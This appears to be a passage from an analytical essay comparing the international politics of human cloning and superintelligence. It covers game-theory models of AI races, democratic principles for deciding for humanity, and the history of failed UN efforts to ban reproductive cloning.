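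Reproductive cloning is new too, but a mistake with it would do far less harm than a mistake with superintelligence. Many countries have fertility doctors, so N may be large and some government may well misjudge the risk. If it does, a small number of children will suffer before it can reverse its decision. Far fewer states could build superintelligence, which keeps N small for now, but a single error might be catastrophic.

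### Competition between states

A state might permit something bad by mistake, but competition could also make it permit something it knows to be bad. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, illustrates this with the rise of agriculture. Early farmers had more malnutrition and disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farming communities were larger and tended to beat hunter-gatherers in fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although hardly anyone would have chosen this for humanity.

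States can evidently resist some of this pressure. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and they could compete better with cheaper energy. He warns that states might lose this freedom to accept a disadvantage if growth slows and people become poor again. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that under certain conditions only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control such competition.

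McIntosh applied the same reasoning to biology. He predicted that states would permit human enhancement for fear of falling behind an adversary, and thought it virtually certain that attempts to regulate it would fail. A 2004 survey of stem cell rules in thirty countries found no two alike, which is some evidence that countries would not agree. But such differences do not amount to an arms race, and cloning gives governments little reason to start one. A cloned soldier would take about eighteen years to grow up and would be no better than the original. Research cloning does attract laboratories and investment, which Germany lost to other countries, but losing them need not threaten a state's security.

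A state that built superintelligence might gain power over every rival. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who report both statements, think the United States is partly driving the race. They write that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they warn the United States against provoking it.

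There is, however, some evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. A company's roadmap is not a national policy, but American officials may find it hard to tell the two apart. Even an exaggerated belief that China is racing could start a real race, because it gives the United States a reason to race, and China then has a reason to follow.

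### A game for two states

A game between two states shows when one state's permission puts the other at risk. The payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Each state decides whether to develop superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one develops it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both develop it, each gets 1. But if either state or both develop it, there is a probability p of ruin, in which case both get −10.

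A state that develops alone therefore expects 4(1 − p) − 10p, which is 4 − 14p. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| This state's choice | If the other holds back | If the other develops |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −10p |
| Develop | 4 − 14p | 1 − 11p |

If the other state holds back, developing is the better choice when 4 − 14p is greater than 3, which means p is below 1/14, or about 7%. If the other state develops, developing too is better whenever p is below 100%, because 1 − 11p is then greater than −10p.

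If p is below 7%, each state does best by developing, whatever the other does. This is a **prisoner's dilemma**. If p is 3%, both states develop and expect 0.67 each, whereas each would have had 3 if both had held back. Promises cannot help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. Enforcement could help, because in this game a guaranteed penalty for developing, worth slightly more than 1, would make holding back the better choice in every case.

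Above 7%, a state no longer does better by developing when the other holds back. At 10%, it expects 2.6 from developing alone, which is less than it gets if both hold back. But if it expects the other to develop, it would still rather develop too and get −0.1 than hold back and get −1. This is an **assurance game**, which has two stable outcomes, one where both states develop and one where both hold back. Both prefer the second, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

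How much states must trust each other before holding back also depends on the risk, and they need less trust when the danger is greater. A state should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is above (1 − p)/13p. That threshold is 69% when p is 10%, and 31% when p is 20%.

States act on their own estimates of p, which may differ. Suppose one state puts it at 3% and the other at 20%. The first will develop regardless. The second knows this and develops as well, even though it expects a payoff of −1.2 from the race and would have had 3 if both had held back. Reassurance from the worried state won't solve the problem, because the confident state isn't developing out of fear of being cheated. To hold back, it would need either better evidence about the risk or a penalty for developing.

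Expert estimates of the risk fall on both sides of this line. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, and at that risk the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But Scher and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who puts it at 10% to 25%. But it is governments that would have to hold back, and they may not share the experts' beliefs.

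The line also depends on the payoffs. It equals the extra gain from developing alone, here 1, divided by the difference between the payoffs for winning and ruin, here 14. If ruin were worth −100, restraint could be stable once the risk reached about 1%. If winning alone were worth 8, the risk would have to reach about 28%. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction will also find it harder to trust that rival.

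### What more detailed models add

Several researchers think the real contest is an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls it a "trust dilemma" and stresses that states can restrain themselves out of self-interest alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by placing a higher value on mutual restraint, arguing that cooperation reduces the danger of war as well as the danger from AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that if the risk of catastrophe is 10% and winning is worth at most one and a half times as much as cooperation, a state would need odds of winning the race of about three to one in its favor to justify cheating.

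*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much less hopeful. It argues that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because everyone suffers it equally whoever causes it. In the right-hand column of the game, the other state is already developing, and this state faces the same probability of ruin whatever it does. Making ruin ten times worse would lower both of its payoffs by the same amount and leave its choice unchanged.

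But in the left-hand column, ruin happens only if this state causes it, so the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether somebody else will build superintelligence anyway, though it also matters whether a second developer raises the risk. If one project carries a 10% risk and two together carry more than about 18%, a state in this game should hold back even while its rival builds.

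Roussel and colleagues build a fuller model in which one state may be ahead and nobody is sure how hard superintelligence is to build. They assume that a state that pauses is completely safe and a state that races has a 15% chance of catastrophe. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys whose answers varied widely.

Consider two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology. Under the formulas, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing while the other state races makes sense only once losing control is nearly nine times as bad. Between those thresholds, a pause depends on the states trusting each other. Both thresholds fall when the technology is more uncertain or the winner's prize is smaller.

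Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in each state's interest, and that rising concern since 2023 has made it more plausible. Their evidence of concern is mostly open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes, which require much less sacrifice from governments than giving up a race. They also expect restraint to become harder with more than two players. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, and one of the researchers, Dung, also helped write two of the other papers that favour restraint. The agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent findings would be.

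Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern using a different method in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is medium, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not.

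Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and let a be the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they advance together at top speed. Racing makes profits grow faster than pacing does by (1 − g)a. Two equally advanced firms that start at the edge of safety do better by pacing once the effective rate of disaster from racing exceeds this amount. If a is 10% a year and safety advances half as fast as the firms can, the threshold is 5% a year. Faster safety research lowers the threshold, because firms that wait for it give up less profit growth.

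Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Even if two states fear the technology enough to want assurance that the other is holding back, each must be able to find out what the other is doing.

### Pausing alone

If the United States is unsure whether it can trust the other state, it could still pause alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that this would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, also think a pause by one country is not enough, because they estimate it might gain only about six months.

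The two-state game supports their doubts if the pause is meant to last. At a 10% risk, a state that holds back while its rival develops expects a payoff of −1, and a state that joins the race expects −0.1. Holding back alone would be better only if it cut the risk of ruin from 10% to below 1%. Roussel and colleagues also describe a case in which a cautious leader pauses and the laggard speeds up, seeing a chance to overtake.

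A temporary pause is easier to defend, because a leader can stop until its rival draws level without falling behind. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader pauses until either safety research or the other firm catches up. Six months of safety work might be well worth the lost lead, and the rival might take the pause as a sign that restraint is possible. If China is not really racing, the leader could pause for longer without losing much ground. But Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe could take decades, and no country has a lead that long.

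## Who has the right to decide for humanity

A danger to every country is a reason for a common rule, but it doesn't settle who may write it. If the United States and China agreed on a limit for superintelligence and forced it on everyone else, the limit would apply worldwide, but more than three quarters of humanity would have had no part in the decision. Someone could want a worldwide rule and still deny that those two governments had any right to make it.

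### The all-affected principle

The **all-affected principle** is the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The paper illustrates the principle with a novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Under the principle, people in the stormier countries should have a say even if every American supports the project.

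The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend voting rights beyond a country's borders. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) describes a deeper problem, first identified by the philosopher Robert Goodin. If only the people a decision actually affects may vote on it, often nobody can say who they are until the vote is over, because that depends on which side wins. For example, everyone is exposed to the danger if the world permits superintelligence, but if the world forbids it, the people who lose most may be patients it would have cured.

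Goodin would include everyone whom the decision could possibly affect. Because a dollar spent on one project could have gone to another anywhere on Earth, almost any decision could affect almost anyone. He accepts this, and would ideally give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and wants arrangements that come close. Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle to determine which group of voters should decide which questions, and it cannot do that if it gives every question to everybody.

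*The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) mentions a middle option, which is to count the people a decision will probably affect. This would not work well for superintelligence. It would exclude someone with a 10% chance of being killed by another country's experiment and include someone who is certain to lose five dollars, even though the first person has a better claim to a vote. A sensible test should consider how bad the effect is as well as how likely.

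Fung and Gray think it more natural, though harder to arrange, to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Extinction would affect everyone about equally, which favours one vote each. A cloning clinic affects the couple, the woman who carries the pregnancy and the child far more than a stranger abroad.

Goodin thinks it does no harm to let unaffected people vote, because they would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand people with a stake in a vote and a million without one. Even if the thousand all vote the same way and the million vote at random, the thousand will lose about one time in six, because a million random votes typically leave a margin of about a thousand one way or the other. If each of the million has a 50.1% chance of voting against them instead of 50%, the thousand will usually lose. Lagerspetz points out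 that real voters do favor one side, whether from prejudice or from "nosy" preferences about how other people live. In a world vote on the fertility clinic, billions of people who merely disapproved could outvote a few thousand infertile couples.

A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote to everyone who must obey a law. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges appealed to it when she argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. But a licence to build superintelligence requires nothing of foreigners, so this principle would give them no vote on it, though they would get a vote on a worldwide ban. It seems odd to let people vote on a ban that would protect them but not on a licence that could endanger them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-affected principle must supplement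 this one in any case.

Neither principle can give future people a vote. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that this breaks no rule, because today's decisions cannot affect people living several generations from now. One defence of this claim is that different policies lead to different people being born, so nobody in the distant future could say that another policy would have made them better off. Those who doubt this could appoint a guardian to speak for future people, but Lagerspetz replies that representation counts as participation only when people can authorise their representatives. It may be more useful to leave later generations a choice, which favours a moratorium on superintelligence over a decision to build it.

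### The case for a treaty to protect the species

The legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argue in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, their paper on cloning, that no scientist, company or nation acting alone has the right to alter the human species.

They argue that people have equal rights because they all belong to one species. The world condemns slavery and genocide as crimes against humanity because such acts concern the whole species. Cloning and inheritable genetic changes could alter what it means to be human, and so weaken the basis of everyone's rights. A scientist therefore has no more right to redesign humans than to design a lethal virus. A national parliament has no right to decide either, because the question concerns everyone and only "a body that is representative of everyone on the planet" should answer it.

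Under the precautionary principle, anyone who proposes a dangerous activity must show that it is likely to do more good than harm. Annas and colleagues think only a ban can place this burden of proof on supporters of cloning, who would then have to change the law before they begin. They also think the ban must be international, because scientists can move. When American lawmakers threatened to stop the physicist Richard Seed from cloning people, he said he would open a clinic in Mexico or join a project in Japan.

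Their draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species" would require its parties to:

- prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with an embryo, egg or sperm that someone has intentionally given an inheritable genetic change
- prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy by any cloning technique, which would cover methods that many national bans miss
- regulate fertility clinics and embryo laboratories.

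A state that joined the treaty could not opt out of any part of it. The draft would leave research cloning legal, though countries could discuss adding a moratorium on it. Annas and colleagues also want to make both kinds of pregnancy international crimes.

Annas and colleagues accept that an exception to their draft treaty might one day be justified, for example if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, but the draft has no procedure for granting one. It creates a conference of the parties only to oversee the treaty, and the conference would not represent countries that had not joined. In a footnote, they call the United Nations the only current candidate for a body that represents everyone.

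The argument for letting the United Nations decide for humanity assumes that it represents everyone democratically. It is unclear which UN body would decide. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, while five states have a veto in the Security Council. Governments choose the delegates to both, and many of those governments are not freely elected. The United Nations therefore includes nearly every country but does not represent everyone in the sense the argument requires.

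### Does cloning alter the species?

The argument assumes that cloning alters the species, but a clone has a genome that somebody else already had. Annas and colleagues call cloning "genetic duplication" rather than genetic mixing, to argue that the US Constitution's protection of reproduction does not cover it. That description weakens their argument about the species, because copying a genome adds nothing new to the species.

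The geneticist Richard Lewontin went further and described the donor as an earlier child of the clone's parents, because half of a clone's chromosomes came from a mother and half from a father, as everyone's do. Annas and colleagues reply that this view reduces people to containers for their parents' genes and would let parents copy a grown son without asking him. Their objection is a good reason to require the donor's consent, but it does not show that copying him would change the species.

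They have two better replies. The first is that humans have always reproduced sexually, and cloning would make this optional. If most people reproduced by cloning instead, the species would be different. But a few thousand clones would change it little, and most of them could have children in the usual way.

The other reply is that cloning would lead to genetic modification. A parent who may choose a child's entire genome will ask why they cannot choose a single trait, and the scientists who cloned Dolly had always wanted to improve animals, not just copy them. But the first article of the draft bans inheritable modification whether or not cloning is legal. Annas and colleagues also trust regulation to keep research cloning from leading to reproductive cloning. They would bar fertility doctors from using cloned embryos and forbid anyone to freeze them. If those rules can work, rules might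 also keep reproductive cloning from leading to genetic modification.

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention draws a similar distinction. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* notes that the convention is unusual among binding human rights treaties because it protects the species as well as individuals. The convention's original text forbids interventions meant to change the genes of descendants. The ban on cloning came later, in a separate protocol about creating a person genetically identical to another.

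The argument about the species therefore supports a ban on inheritable modification much better than a ban on cloning. The best argument against cloning is the danger to mothers and children. Annas and colleagues reported in 2002 that only 3% to 5% of cloning attempts in animals produced a successful pregnancy, and that a third of the offspring died shortly before or after birth. This danger is a strong reason for a ban, but a national parliament can act on it without asking the rest of humanity.

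Their claim about who may decide fits superintelligence better, even though superintelligence would not change human genes. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, compares building it to bringing a new and smarter species to Earth. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he says everybody needs a say in that decision, not just "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco". If the comparison is right, one company's success could change every person's position in the world at once, which no cloning clinic could do.

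### Five ways to count one vote

Giving everybody a say still leaves open how to count the votes. Suppose a treaty has halted work on superintelligence, and the world must decide whether to let one supervised project go ahead. This imaginary world has 100 states and 8 billion people:

| Group | States | People | Governments | People in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states, able to build it | 2 | 2 billion | For | 45% |
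| Other large states | 8 | 4 billion | For | 60% |
| Smaller states | 90 | 2 billion | Against | 30% |

The result depends on the rule, although nobody changes their mind:

| Rule | Result | Who wins | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Rejected, 90 to 10 | Smaller states, with a quarter of the people | People in large states |
| Governments vote, weighted by population | Approved, with 75% | Governments of populous states | Smaller states, and opponents in large states |
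| Consent of the leading states | Approved | Two governments | The other 98 states, and most people in the leading two |
| Elected world parliament | Rejected, 51% to 49% | The majority of individuals | Governments of populous states |
| Random assembly of 1,000 people | Probably rejected | Ordinary people, if the sample is fair | Governments, and people who want to vote representatives out |

One state, one vote protects small countries from large ones, but it gives a person in a smaller state 45 times the voting weight of a person in a leading one. Population weighting corrects this but lets each government vote on behalf of all its people. In this example, 2.7 billion people who oppose the project live in states that vote for it, so their numbers help it pass.

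**Consent of the leading states** has a practical advantage, because those are the states that would have to stop. The US–China council that Scher and colleagues propose follows a similar logic. But much of the world may not trust either country to decide. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27% trusted China, and 53% trusted the European Union.

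A **world parliament** would count supporters and opponents in every country only if people could elect its members freely. If governments appointed them, the result would be close to weighting each country's vote by population. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, notes that wide voting rights came very late in the democratisation of individual countries. This is his reply to people who dismiss a United Nations chamber with seats allocated by population as wildly unrealistic.

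A **random citizens' assembly** needs no elections, and its members could spend weeks questioning experts before deciding, which might well change their minds. But opinion is so evenly divided that if members voted as soon as they arrived, an assembly of 1,000 would by chance approve the project about one time in five, even though most people opposed it. A country of eight million people would have only one member on average, and voters could not vote members out.

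The default also matters. If a decision needed two thirds of the world parliament, neither side would have enough votes, so a prohibition already in force would stay, and without one the project would remain legal.

Governments have disagreed so little about reproductive cloning that most of these rules would probably lead to a ban. The choice of rule would matter much more for research cloning.

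### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

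Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, says it is not a ban in the usual sense but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That describes only the first condition. Under the second, the public could refuse superintelligence because they did not want to live with it, even if every scientist agreed it was safe.

The Statement doesn't say which public must agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or who would measure agreement. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." But the institute's poll covered only the United States, where 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

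Even in one country, poll results depend heavily on the question asked. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely US voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent systems. These results are compatible, because someone can oppose what companies are doing now, prefer standards to a ban and still want superintelligence one day.

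Pollsters do not appear to have asked a worldwide sample the Statement's question. In August 2025, Ready Research's survey tracker, *AI Public Opinion Polling*, listed five questions about banning superintelligence, all from a single country. The closest cross-country evidence is a Politico poll from September 2026, summarised in Russian in Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. In the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, 45% to 51% of people thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models.

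More powerful AI did not have majority support in any of the six countries, but there was hardly a clear majority for slowing down either. Those countries contain only about 8% of the world's people, and opinion elsewhere may be warmer. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic, and North America and Europe as more sceptical. But people who like today's chatbots may not want a machine that outperforms everyone at everything.

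Measuring buy-in fairly would require asking people in every country the same question about a specific project. The poll would also have to wait for a scientific consensus, since many people who object now might change their minds if the experts did. Somebody would still have to choose between a world average and a majority in each country. With a world average, India and China, which have over a third of the world's people, could help carry a decision that Europe and North America rejected. If every country had to agree, a mistaken majority in one country could block a safe technology.

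### Can strangers outvote each other?

Critics of global democracy object that a vote is democratic only among people who share a public life. Citizens of one country can follow the same debates, hear each other's reasons and learn whether to trust each other. They also decide many questions together, so a group that loses one vote may win the next. A world vote on superintelligence would be a single decision among strangers, most of whom could not read each other's languages.

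Goodin replies in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that it made sense for neighbours to vote together because they once dealt with each other more often and more deeply than with anyone else, not because they lived close together. Trade, war and technology now create such ties across the world, so the same reasoning extends the vote to distant people. They might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide powers. Humanity could then vote on superintelligence without having to decide together about schools or taxes.

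The world's lack of a shared public life also counts against leaving superintelligence to one state. Foreigners share even less with a parliament they cannot elect, and that parliament would expose them to the danger without asking them. This argument is much weaker for cloning, because a cloning clinic in one country does not endanger people abroad.

Some evidence suggests that people would accept common decisions. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports a survey of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, most of whom wanted nations to work together on common threats even if it meant compromising on some national interests. Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The Universal Republic* that even a democratic world state could last without becoming despotic. But agreeing to compromise is easier than accepting being outvoted by people in other countries, especially when the stakes are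 this high.

The trust a vote requires also depends on what the losing side could lose. If a vote keeps a prohibition on superintelligence in place, opponents of the prohibition can campaign for another vote, but its supporters may never get a second chance if it is lifted. That is a good reason to require a larger majority to lift the prohibition than to keep it.

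## The attempt at a worldwide ban on human cloning

States debated a ban on reproductive cloning on and off from 1997 to 2015, at UNESCO and at the United Nations in New York, without producing a worldwide treaty. It should have been one of the easiest binding decisions for them to make. Almost every government opposes reproductive cloning, nobody had yet cloned a child, and states would not have had to give up a weapon or an existing industry.

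### The first declarations and the European protocol

UNESCO adopted its declaration on the human genome in November 1997, within a year of the news about Dolly the sheep. It was the first international instrument to prohibit reproductive cloning, according to UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008). Article 11 gives reproductive cloning as an example of a practice contrary to human dignity and says that such practices "shall not be permitted". The World Health Organization passed resolutions against cloning in 1997 and 1998, and the UN General Assembly endorsed UNESCO's declaration in December 1998, but neither the declaration nor the resolutions were legally binding.

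The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits creating a human being who is genetically identical to another, living or dead. The preamble acknowledges that some cloning techniques may advance science and medicine, and the official commentary leaves each country to define "human being" for itself. A country that counts the early embryo as a human being can therefore read the protocol as a ban on all cloning, while a country that does not can read it as a ban only on cloned births.

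The protocol came into force in March 2001, after five ratifications. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, 24 countries have ratified it, just over half of the Council's 46 members. The most recent was Türkiye, in November 2017. Nine more have signed without ratifying, including Italy, Sweden and France, which signed on the first day. The database lists neither Germany nor Britain.

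This is partly because a country cannot ratify the protocol without also ratifying the Oviedo Convention, which bans creating human embryos for research. Britain licenses such research, so joining a ban on cloned babies would have drawn it into a separate dispute about embryos. Negotiations over a worldwide ban at the United Nations in New York soon ran into the same dispute.

### Two treaties that nobody could combine

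In August 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to take up an "International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings". Their proposal covered only reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone opposed. But a group of states led by Costa Rica, with American support, wanted a treaty against all human cloning.

States that supported research cloning offered a compromise. A 2003 draft, as summarised by the United Nations, would have required parties to ban reproductive cloning and control other forms by legislation or a moratorium. The General Assembly's legal committee never voted on the substance. Iran, speaking for the Islamic states, moved to postpone the question for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but McCook's *UN proposes cloning compromise* reported that the 191 members were still split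 between two rival resolutions in late 2004.

Both treaties would have banned reproductive cloning. The deadlock makes sense only in light of how each side ranked the alternatives:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| States against all cloning | Ban on all cloning | No treaty | Ban on reproductive cloning only |
| States in favour of research cloning | Ban on reproductive cloning only | No treaty | Ban on all cloning |

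According to Langlois, states that opposed all cloning feared that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning. They may also have opposed a partial ban for tactical reasons, because a ban on cloned babies was popular, and once it existed, a ban on research cloning would have had to win support on its own. Under a total ban, states that wanted research cloning would have lost a possible source of treatments in exchange for a ban on cloned babies that they could pass at home anyway.

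Both sides could accept having no treaty, and they had little to lose by waiting because nobody seemed able to clone a child yet. A vote could not have settled the matter either, because a majority that adopts a treaty cannot make the minority ratify it.

The states that wanted the narrower ban could have signed a treaty among themselves. The treaty would have had some value because it would have stopped later governments from quietly repealing their bans. But it would have bound mostly countries that already opposed reproductive cloning and had laws against it. The United States, which had no federal law against it and wanted the wider ban, probably would not have joined.

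### The declaration of March 2005

In November 2004 the legal committee gave up on a treaty and began work on a non-binding declaration based on an Italian proposal. A working group revised the text in February 2005, and the committee approved it by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. On 8 March the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. The votes in favour were 71% of those cast for or against, but came from only 44% of the membership.

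The main sentence asks states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. One diplomat called the text intentionally ambiguous, according to The Scientist's *UN bans reproductive cloning*. The text is ambiguous in two places.

"Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which implies that every form of cloning offends human dignity and that states should ban them all. It can also mean "to the extent that", which implies that states should ban only the forms that offend human dignity. Each state then has to work out which forms those are.

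The meaning of "human life" is just as uncertain, because the text does not specify when life begins. Spain's representative wanted "human being" instead. South Korea's representative objected in committee that the term "human life" meant different things in different countries and cultures, according to the United Nations record.

Governments responded to the declaration's ambiguity in different ways. Uganda voted for the declaration because it opposed destroying embryos. South Africa abstained. It thought the ambiguity was deliberate and would let countries continue their research, and it planned to go on regulating research cloning, which it considered consistent with the declaration. Thailand voted against but said that states should decide for themselves whether the text prohibited research cloning. Britain, India and the Netherlands voted against because somebody might read it as a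 total ban.

Journalists and campaigners also disagreed about what the declaration covered. The Scientist's headline mentioned only reproductive cloning, while UN News' was *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). C-Fam, a campaign group opposed to all cloning, celebrated a "historic pro-life victory" in *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*. Bernard Siegel, a lobbyist who wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, said the declaration was meant to mask the failure to get a worldwide ban on research cloning, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*.

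The vote is therefore a poor guide to what governments thought about cloning. Norway had banned both kinds of cloning at home, but it voted against the declaration because the text lacked consensus. Hungary voted in favour mainly to send a message against the birth of cloned children, a message that nearly all the declaration's opponents would have endorsed. Germany voted in favour and France against, although they had proposed the original treaty together. Russia and Libya both said they had voted in favour, but the United Nations roll call lists them as absent.

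Many Islamic states abstained, reportedly because they had not agreed whether embryonic stem cell research was legitimate medicine or the destruction of human life. Mali described abstention as the common position of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, but several members, including Saudi Arabia and Morocco, voted in favour.

The declaration changed little. Britain, India, Japan and South Korea said at once that it would not affect their policies, and even governments that voted for it committed themselves to very little. Australia, which then prohibited all human cloning, supported the declaration in March 2005, but in December 2006 its parliament legalised research cloning under licence. If the General Assembly had adopted a binding treaty against all human cloning and Australia had joined it, Australia could not have legalised research cloning without breaking or leaving the treaty.

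### The 2007 study

Two years later, researchers at the United Nations University tried to revive the talks. They recommended the compromise that had failed in New York, a binding ban on reproductive cloning alone. In the United Nations University's *Expect birth of first human clone soon, says UNU report* (2007), the lawyer Brendan Tobin said governments opposed reproductive cloning mostly because it was likely to produce children with serious deformities or degenerative diseases. He thought a ban was urgent because that objection would weaken as the technique improved, making a ban less likely. If states failed to agree, he wanted them to prepare to protect cloned people from discrimination.

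The argument about timing is a problem for supporters of a permanent ban. If states agree mainly because cloning is dangerous to the child, a treaty that outlasts the danger would bind many of them to a view they no longer hold. A moratorium with a review would better fit the reasons those states gave. People who think cloning is wrong however safe it becomes would want a permanent ban adopted soon.

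*Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable* (Tobin, Kuppuswamy and colleagues, 2007) also considered whether customary international law might already ban reproductive cloning. It found strong evidence that states followed such a rule and believed the law required it. More than fifty countries had legislated against reproductive cloning, none had legislated to allow it, and the General Assembly had endorsed UNESCO's declaration unanimously.

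But fifty countries are only about a quarter of the world's states, and a parliament may ban cloning without thinking that international law requires it. Even Tobin seems not to have regarded the matter as settled, since he warned that the International Court of Justice might find reproductive cloning legal in some countries.

### UNESCO changes its mind

UNESCO's director-general asked the organisation's bioethicists to take up the study. They work through two committees of 36 members each. The International Bioethics Committee consists of independent experts, and the Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee represents states and comments on the experts' proposals.

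In 2008, a working group of four experts, from Estonia, Israel, China and Egypt, began examining whether anything had changed enough since 2005 to justify a new attempt at a worldwide ban. They thought it had, because scientists had learned to turn ordinary body cells into stem cells that behave much like embryonic ones, which might one day allow reproductive cloning by another route. The group therefore proposed to define reproductive cloning by its purpose, so that the definition would also cover newer techniques. It would include any technical manipulation of a human embryo, outside regulated fertility treatment, that ended with placing the embryo in a womb.

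The working group also proposed treating reproductive cloning separately from all other embryo research, because there was "no room for achieving consensus" on the moral status of the embryo. It recommended a binding convention against reproductive cloning in September 2008.

It did not hold that position for long:

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | The working group recommends a binding convention |
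| June 2009 | After doubts in both committees, the group calls a new instrument premature and recommends more dialogue |
| October 2010 | An enlarged group recommends a convention or a moratorium |
| May–June 2011 | The group repeats this, but the expert committee does not adopt its statement |
| September 2011 | The state committee asks UNESCO only to keep following developments |
| October 2015 | The expert committee recommends a binding ban |

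In 2010 the experts called a binding ban "imperative". When they met the state representatives a few days later, the American delegation asked why a convention was "back on the table", according to Langlois, who was there. Germany and Brazil also preferred the existing arrangements. One of the experts asked them why a convention that had seemed timely in 2001 was premature nine years later.

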